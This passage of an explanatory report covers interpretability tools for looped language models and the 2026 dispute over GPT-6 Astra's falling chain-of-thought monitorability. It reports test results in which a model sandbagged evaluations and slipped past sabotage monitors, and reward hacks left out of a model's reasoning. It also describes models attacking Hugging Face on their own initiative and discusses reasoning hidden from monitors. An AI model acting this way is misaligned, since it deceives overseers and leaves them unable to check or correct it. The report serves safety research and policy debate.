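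### Words that change in Ouro

One forum user ran the larger Ouro model and decoded its output after every loop. For more than 95 per cent of tokens, all the loops gave the same word. The user suggested that a monitor could concentrate on the rest, where the extra depth changed the output. But many of the changes were changes of phrasing, and the decoded words didn't show why a change had happened.

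The share of unchanged tokens depends on the text. In the Jacobian-lens study, Ouro's top word after one loop matched its final choice for about 60 per cent of tokens in Wikipedia articles, rising to 92 per cent after three. Olszowiec and colleagues' figures for model answers lie in between. A model's own writing is probably easier for it to predict than an encyclopedia's. Even when the top word stays the same, later loops may be preparing information that later tokens use through attention.

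### Does looping make a model easier to read?

Some researchers who have worked with Huginn think people can read what happens between loops, because a looped model has fewer distinct weights to study and training makes its state readable after every loop. One of them suggested on a forum that having to be ready to output a word at any moment might also keep the model's internal concepts closer to human language.

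Huginn's loops are so nearly identical that a Jacobian lens fitted to one works on all the others. An untied model of the same depth would need a separate lens for each layer.

One objection is that a single word per loop doesn't explain the model's computation. Engels and colleagues, in their study of DiffusionGemma, distinguish variable transparency, which means understanding snapshots of a model's state, from algorithmic transparency, which means being able to reconstruct from those snapshots how the model reached its output. The logit lens gives some variable transparency but very little algorithmic transparency. A written chain of thought gives more of both, because it is a sequence of many words and the model has to work from what it wrote.

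Each loop of a looped model receives the whole hidden state from the previous loop, and the decoded word captures very little of it. *Dense Supervision Is Not Enough* (Sharma and Vu, 2026) gives a simple example of what a readout can miss. If the readout rescales the state before decoding it, the states (3, 4) and (300, 400) become the same vector, so they give the same word and the same loss. But the next loop may add its update before rescaling, and the same update then changes the smaller state far more in proportion to its size. In a 44-million-parameter model trained with a loss after each of its four loops, the final state's average length was 39,207, compared with 44 when the readout skipped the rescaling. Resetting the length at every loop barely changed the model's predictions, so the growth wasn't hiding useful computation. It does show that training a model to be readable after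 every loop controls only the part of the state that the readout uses.

Experiments that edit the state suggest that its readable part affects the answer, but that a single word captures only some of that part. In the Jacobian-lens study, removing the direction for the answer word left Huginn with none of its previously correct answers, Ouro with 19 per cent and Qwen with 53 per cent. Removing one relevant concept during Ouro's second loop changed none of 42 answers, because the later loops rebuilt it. Removing the ten word directions that best described the state left only 6 of the 42 correct, while removing ten random word directions did little damage.

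A direct test would replace the state between loops with a few decoded words and check whether the model still worked. DiffusionGemma passed a test of this kind, but the decoding studies of Huginn and Ouro did not include one.

Whether looping makes a model easier to interpret also depends on the comparison. One forum commenter who had studied Huginn judged it easier to interpret than an ordinary model of the same depth but harder than one with the same number of parameters. That seems right for a small block like Huginn's. Its 32 loops provide 32 readable points where an untied 132-layer model would have a long unreadable stretch, but they also add 124 layers of computation to an eight-layer model, and people can only sample that computation.

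### Other tools

A probe can look for specific information that the decoded word leaves out, such as whether the model's answer is likely to be wrong. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) trained probes at three layers in each of Ouro's four loops to rank finished answers by quality, and found that quality was easier to read from later loops. *Latent Thinking Optimization* (2026) used a classifier trained on Huginn's states as a reward signal.

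Sesodia and colleagues checked their probes by refitting each one on shuffled labels and counting only the improvement over that control. Rodrigues and Kang tested whether HRM used the information their probes found. The probes detected rule violations in a sudoku from HRM's state with almost 90 per cent accuracy, but erasing the directions they relied on did no more harm than erasing random ones. In the Sokoban network, by contrast, editing the decoded plans changed the network's moves.

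Sparse autoencoders don't require people to choose in advance what to look for. They learn a large dictionary of directions and represent each hidden state as a combination of a few of them. People then try to label the directions. Rodrigues and Kang trained sparse autoencoders on HRM and removed the 50 most active dictionary entries. Sudoku accuracy fell by 3.6 points, compared with 3.4 points when they removed 50 random entries. In a version of HRM trained with fuller backpropagation, each removal lowered accuracy by about 30 points. The dictionary captured something the network needed, but did not isolate it in a small set of entries that a person could inspect instead of the whole dictionary.

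The newest approach trains a language model to describe a hidden state in ordinary English. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), a natural language autoencoder has two parts. The first is a copy of the model under study that receives a hidden state in place of a word and writes a description. The second tries to rebuild the state from the description alone, and training rewards descriptions that allow a close match. A description of a sentence or two can hold far more information than the single word the logit lens gives.

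A description can be good enough to rebuild a state without explaining it well. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a test in which such descriptions picked out the right state from 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time, yet simple probes were better at classifying the same states. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result. An autoencoder described how the states of models trained to conceal a secret word differed from the original model's, and for most of the models, the description revealed the word.

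| Tool | What it gives | Looped models tested by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens, with exit layers where needed | the likely next word | Huginn, Ouro, Parcae, a converted Llama |
| Jacobian lens | words that influence what comes next | Huginn, Ouro |
| Probes | the answer to one chosen question | Huginn, Ouro, HRM, the Sokoban network |
| Sparse autoencoders | a combination of learned features | HRM, TRM; apparently not Huginn or Ouro |
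| Natural language autoencoders | a description in English | apparently none |

Describing the differences between successive states could suit looped models, since each difference is exactly what one loop contributed. Huginn's loops are nearly identical, which also suggests that one autoencoder might work for all of them. Both ideas are untested. Such work would need to avoid a limitation of the Jacobian lens, which detects only content that affects the model's next words and so would miss a plan held for later.

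## What did GPT-6 Astra show about looping and monitoring?

GPT-6 Astra showed that a leading model's chain of thought can become much less useful for monitoring in a single generation, but not that looping was the cause. OpenAI measured and published the decline. By early December 2026 it had not confirmed that Astra loops, and its researchers mostly attribute the decline to the model's greater intelligence.

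### Six days in September

*The Information* published its report on 1 September 2026, citing an unnamed person with knowledge of Astra's development. The report likened OpenAI's method to Huginn's and said the company was limiting the method's use to keep the chain of thought readable. Gizmodo noted that, on the same day, OpenAI promised to deploy Astra with additional chain-of-thought monitoring.

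Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied on X within hours, writing that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". He said that the depth of the computation graph in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He also called chain-of-thought monitoring fragile and said it was getting worse for reasons that did not depend on architecture. When Hashim's publication, *Transformer*, asked for more detail, OpenAI referred it to that post.

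OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. It acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Three days later, Pachocki wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that OpenAI's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring was "progressively diminishing".

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Astra repeats some of its layers | *The Information*'s unnamed source; not confirmed or denied by OpenAI |
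| Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's | Pachocki, on the record |
| Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than Sol's | OpenAI's own tests |
| Looping caused the decline | Suspected by some outsiders; OpenAI researchers disagree |

Pachocki's figure limits how deep Astra can be but does not show whether it loops. If GPT-4 had 100 layers, for example, Astra could have a 50-layer stack that runs four times or 200 separate layers. Raschka makes the same point, though he thinks Astra very probably loops. Pachocki also did not say whether any loops share a cache. A shared cache would let computation that the model doesn't write out build up from one token to the next.

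Press accounts sometimes go further than Pachocki's own post, which mentions only depth. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model …*, reports that OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of the looped design. On 5 December, a LessWrong post by draganover (2026), *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, still described Astra as "reportedly" looped.

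Astra seems to be the only frontier model reported to loop. The looped models with public designs are far smaller. Besides ByteDance's Ouro, Raschka describes Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open-weight model from July 2026 that runs a stack of 22 layers twice. Its developers found that a third pass improved results slightly but wasn't worth the extra computation.

### What OpenAI measured

To measure monitorability, OpenAI gives a monitor model records of the tested model's behaviour and checks how much misbehaviour it catches. If the tested model misbehaves in 100 runs and the monitor flags 80 of them, the monitor's recall is 80 per cent. One kind of monitor gets the prompt and the chain of thought, another gets the prompt and the tested model's actions, and a third gets everything.

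OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability in Astra's system card, which describes the model's safety testing. According to a finding from the card quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, even monitors that saw everything did significantly worse on Astra than on Sol at most output lengths.

The decline was uneven. One commentator who reviewed OpenAI's charts found that Astra stayed close to Sol on several tests. Most of the drop came from tests of destructive actions and sabotage, and from health questions.

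OpenAI also measured chain-of-thought controllability, or how well a model can change what it writes in its chain of thought when told to. In chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed such instructions 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 16.1 per cent for Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 Thinking. Low scores reassure developers because a model that can't control its chain of thought probably can't disguise it either.

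The most worrying results came from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to avoid detection. Astra could deliberately underperform on an evaluation without being caught, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. But OpenAI found no sign that Astra could conceal long reasoning inside innocent-looking text. When OpenAI gave Astra a hidden mathematics task, a monitor with full access that was set to check for such work always detected it. OpenAI concluded that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

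That conclusion may be too optimistic. Korbak and colleagues had warned that a model could write out all of a plan except the incriminating step, and the monitor in the mathematics test was looking for a known kind of work.

OpenAI says that Astra is nevertheless better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. But some of OpenAI's evidence for this relies on reading the chain of thought, so lower monitorability weakens that evidence.

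The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, had limited time with Astra and could not finish its tests of monitoring during long agent tasks. It estimated that Astra's time horizon on mathematics without written working was about 30 minutes, far above earlier GPT models, but warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training.

### Why monitoring got harder

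Raschka's explanation is the simplest: a stronger model makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less, so it writes less. OpenAI's smaller GPT-5.6 Luna uses about 80 per cent more tokens than Sol to reach similar results, and he doubts that anyone considers Sol much less interpretable for using fewer. He accepts that Astra's written reasoning is shorter and less informative than Sol's, but sees no evidence that looping is the cause.

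This account explains the shorter working better than the whole decline in monitorability. In OpenAI's comparison, Astra was less monitorable than Sol at most output lengths, so a page of Astra's working tends to reveal less than a page of Sol's. Greater ability could still be the reason, because a stronger model may do more between written steps.

Reinforcement learning is another candidate. Pachocki says OpenAI tries never to reward or punish the chain of thought itself, so that a model has no direct reason to hide anything there. This has become harder because models now mix reasoning with tool use and messages to people and other AIs, and training has to supervise many of those messages.

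*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google DeepMind's results from the Gemini 4 Argon safety card. In a small experimental run where training acted on the model's reasoning, the share of reward hacks (cheating to earn a higher score) that the model never mentioned in its reasoning rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a comparable run where training could not see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. Cheng also notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro controls its chain of thought better than any other current model. Nobody has reported that Gemini loops, so this degree of control doesn't seem to require looping.

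In March 2026, OpenAI still described its models' reasoning as generally easy to monitor, and had found that more reinforcement learning made the models less able to control it. Tomek Korbak, then at OpenAI, said that Astra, unlike earlier models, became more able to control its reasoning during reinforcement learning. The architecture doesn't change during that stage, so it can't explain the increase by itself, although a looped model might respond differently to the same training.

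Architecture is more directly connected to the other half of the problem, which is what a model can do without writing anything. Korbak attributed the fall in monitorability to a jump in intelligence, not to architecture or direct pressure on the chain of thought. Some outsiders doubt that intelligence explains the whole jump. One commentator would have expected a horizon of five to nine minutes based on Astra's general ability, but AISI estimated 30. Looping could account for part of the gap, but so could contaminated test problems or some other undisclosed change in training.

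### The November study

OpenAI published its most direct investigation on 10 November. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and training data written by other models. Pachocki was one of its senior researchers. The team measured two stand-ins for monitorability, no-CoT capability and controllability, and found that different parts of development affected them:

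| Part of development | Effect OpenAI found |
|---|---|
| Lower perplexity after pretraining | better reasoning without written working |
| Some architectural changes | better reasoning without written working |
| Reinforcement learning | can make the chain of thought more controllable |
| Model-generated training data | can make the chain of thought more controllable |

The architecture result qualifies what Pachocki wrote in September. Monitorability may well have been falling for reasons unrelated to architecture, but OpenAI researchers now report that architectural choices can add to the problem. The finding covers only "some" changes, so it doesn't measure how much looping contributed to the problem in Astra.

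Both stand-ins are imperfect, as OpenAI acknowledges. A model that can solve a problem silently may still write out its working, and a model that can control its chain of thought may never use that ability to mislead anyone. The two abilities are most dangerous together, because a model hiding its reasoning would need to do the sensitive part of a task silently and keep any sign of it out of the text. OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent.

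### Lower perplexity, less writing

A link between perplexity and silent reasoning makes sense because much pretraining text gives results without the working behind them. To predict the digits after "732 + 359 =", a model has to do the addition before it writes the first digit. Training a model to predict ordinary text therefore rewards it for doing more computation inside each forward pass, whether or not it loops.

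On 5 December, draganover collected evidence that models with lower perplexity after pretraining consistently had greater no-CoT capability once their developers had finished training them. The correlation is strong, but successive models also differ in size, data and later training, so it can't isolate the effect of perplexity. In the same post, draganover argues that architectural changes such as looping can raise no-CoT capability further.

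Perplexity and looping are also hard to separate as causes, because developers may use looping to lower perplexity. *SMELT*, a September 2026 study described by Raschka, compared looped and untied mixture-of-experts models with about the same arithmetic per token, the same number of parameters and similar caches. The looped models ran the middle half of their layers twice. The researchers made these models narrower to offset the extra arithmetic, then added experts to restore the parameter count. They estimated that looping reached the same loss with 6.8 to 18 per cent less training compute.

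This is a better result for looping than Schwethelm and colleagues found, perhaps because extra experts can compensate for a looped model's weaker storage of facts. If it holds at Astra's scale, OpenAI could have used looping to reach a lower perplexity on the same budget. If it did, "lower pretraining loss" and "looping" would be overlapping explanations, because looping would have caused part of the reduction in loss.

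The distinction matters for OpenAI's proposal in the autumn to slow AI development by capping perplexity. Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52% … as fast as the open weight frontier*, estimates how much progress such a cap would still allow. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, scores on a broad index of capabilities rose about half as fast as at the open-weight frontier, with a 95 per cent range of 35 to 75 per cent. Ivanov is unsure whether this applies to the leading closed models. If looping also improves silent reasoning at a given perplexity, as draganover argues, a cap would slow the loss of monitorability but not stop it.

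### Does it matter that the layers repeat?

Some researchers think the public argument should have been about depth in general rather than looping. The LessWrong post *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* argues that a 32-layer model looped twice is no harder to monitor than a 64-layer model that runs once, and may be slightly easier, since shared weights limit what the loops can do. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, said he was not too worried about a model with twice GPT-4's effective layers.

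At equal depth this seems mostly right. Looped networks learn some iterative procedures more readily, but the evidence for that advantage in language models is modest. The disagreement is about how depth might increase later. The post's author pointed out that a deeper untied model costs more to pretrain and can't become deeper afterwards. A developer could train a looped model mostly at a low loop count, then raise the count with a little extra training. Nanda, too, thought a slide towards large loop counts would be very bad.

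Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research shared this concern. He first wrote that the news might be "the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". He then said that Astra's loops appeared limited, and that his biggest concern was a natural progression to models that reason almost entirely in hidden states. OpenAI might also have trained Astra with more loops than it uses in deployment, in which case increasing the number would take very little work.

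The published experiments make rapid escalation look less likely than Greenblatt feared. Ouro's scores fell when it ran for more loops than it had used in training, and Parcae's gains flattened near its training count. Loopie's and Nanbeige's developers settled on two passes. Nanbeige's developers also tried sharing the cache between passes, which halved the memory needed but made the model worse, so they released the version with separate caches. The post's author guesses that Astra uses three or four loops.

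The commercial incentive to use looping is probably also weaker than some reports imply. Kahn writes that looped transformers can match standard ones with 50 to 90 per cent less computing power. But looping reduces the number of weights much more reliably than it reduces computation, and *SMELT*'s 6.8 to 18 per cent is a more realistic estimate of the saving in training compute. However, these experiments all used much smaller models than Astra, and none of the developers was trying to make a model reason silently for as long as possible. A company that wanted fast answers without long written working might use extra loops even if they brought little improvement for the added computation.

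### A small step and a precedent

Many critics considered Astra's own depth a secondary issue. Before Pachocki's reply, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who now runs the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI appeared to have crossed one of the industry's few "redlines". Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank, called the move "potentially reckless".

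Wildeford's main argument drew on an incident in July 2026, when several OpenAI models attacked the AI hosting company Hugging Face on their own initiative. Reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways OpenAI and outside investigators could work out what had happened. Greenblatt, who took part in the investigation, said the investigators had relied heavily on the chains of thought. If the models had done the same reasoning in hidden states, the investigators would have had to infer the models' intentions from their actions.

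Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thanked Pachocki for keeping the depth low. But he warned that "even if OpenAI doesn't go further, others might", and urged him to organise an industry-wide standard. His colleague Thomas Larsen had called the news very bad, but partly retracted this after Pachocki's clarification because Astra seemed to add only a little hidden depth.

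Adler's word "redline" suggests a clearer rule than the industry had. In their 2025 paper, Korbak and colleagues asked developers to consider how their decisions affect monitorability, which leaves room to accept a small loss of it in return for a large benefit. People on both sides of the Astra dispute helped write that paper. TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) notes that its authors included Pachocki and researchers from Redwood, where Greenblatt works.

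Still, a strict rule would be easier for outsiders to check, since they would only have to tell whether a company had adopted an opaque form of recurrence, not whether it had adopted too much. Once several companies use a few loops, each further increase looks small. Pachocki accepted that a race was a danger, although he thought exaggerated reports about Astra could start one.

### Was the chain of thought ever a sound foundation?

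Joshua Achiam of OpenAI valued the effort to keep chains of thought legible, but thought the technique was always too fragile to serve as a long-term backstop for safety. He argued that organising the field around it would leave everyone exposed when it failed. Another OpenAI employee, who posts as roon, agreed and predicted that within a year monitors based on a model's internal states would do at least as well as chain-of-thought monitors.

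Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied that even if a tool will probably break eventually, that is no reason to break it early, especially without a replacement. He also rejected the claim that chain-of-thought monitoring was unsound, since researchers, many of them at OpenAI, have developed ways to measure how far people can rely on it. Greenblatt doubted that strong interpretability tools would arrive within a year. He added that they could overtake chain-of-thought monitoring simply because monitoring had lost nearly all its value.

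For now, the evidence on looped models favours Shavit. The words that researchers have decoded between loops show a model's guesses but rarely the reasons for them, so decoding can't yet replace a written chain of thought. Achiam's warning still applies to companies that treat the chain of thought as their main evidence of safety. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes chain-of-thought monitoring as one layer among several. Pachocki hopes to combine it with monitors that read a network's internal states, and calls for training such monitors on a much larger scale.

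By December, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) was reporting a wider problem in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The institute says its pre-release tests show that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

### What a standard could require

Most proposals begin with disclosure. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommended in January 2026 that companies develop and publish standardised evaluations of monitorability. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes four indicators: whether the chain of thought reads naturally, whether it is faithful to the model's actual reasoning, how much misbehaviour monitors detect, and how much the chain of thought helps them do so. Developers would also give outsiders access to the chains of thought. An audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google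 DeepMind found that none disclosed all four indicators.

These measures apply to finished models, but Sheffield and colleagues point out that depth can be checked before training starts. Redwood Research's proposal of 10 September combines depth with two other kinds of evidence.

Companies would run stress tests on their most capable models, including internal prototypes. Testers would ask a model to carry out a harmful side task secretly, first with a simple prompt, then with an optimised one, and finally after training it to succeed. The training matters because a model might otherwise hide its ability. Outside experts would see the unredacted results and run their own experiments, about every six months.

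Each company would also publish a policy on architectures that allow more hidden reasoning, explaining how it identifies them, what evidence would show that one is safe to use, and how it weighs performance against monitorability. Outsiders could verify the depth figures through staff interviews and a whistleblower channel, without seeing the designs, which would protect trade secrets. The proposal also covers agents that send each other hidden states instead of text, because those messages could conceal a lot of reasoning even if each model were shallow.

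Draganover wants every frontier laboratory to publish how its models' no-CoT time horizons change with perplexity, as OpenAI has done. This would take little work and would help show whether a new architecture had raised silent reasoning above the usual trend. To test that for Astra, the trend has to be fitted to earlier models only, because including Astra would pull the line towards its own result.

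Voluntary disclosure may not be enough if competitors gain by not disclosing. Pachocki wants governments, international bodies or a network of outside auditors to enforce minimum safety standards for further development. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, also argued for audits after watching people debate Astra's architecture on social media with almost no reliable information. *Suspicious Minds* (Cullen O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) argues on legal grounds that unmonitorable AI undermines accountability and that gains in capability must not reduce scrutiny.

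The EU already has part of such a system. TNW reports that companies that sign its code of practice for general-purpose AI, as OpenAI has, must send its AI Office a report on each model by the time the model reaches the market. The report covers evaluations and safeguards, and includes five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The office would learn little from inputs and outputs alone about reasoning that a model never wrote down.

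The proposals leave open how much hidden reasoning is too much. Fabien Roger, a safety researcher, once suggested a limit of 100,000 serial operations without readable text, which he estimated would allow about 250 passes through GPT-3. Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher, thought this was a poor criterion. The LessWrong post suggests that 10 or 20 times GPT-4's depth might already be enough for a model to plan a way around oversight. OpenAI wrote in Astra's system card that it would not accept further losses of monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to check alignment, but it did not say what the limit was.
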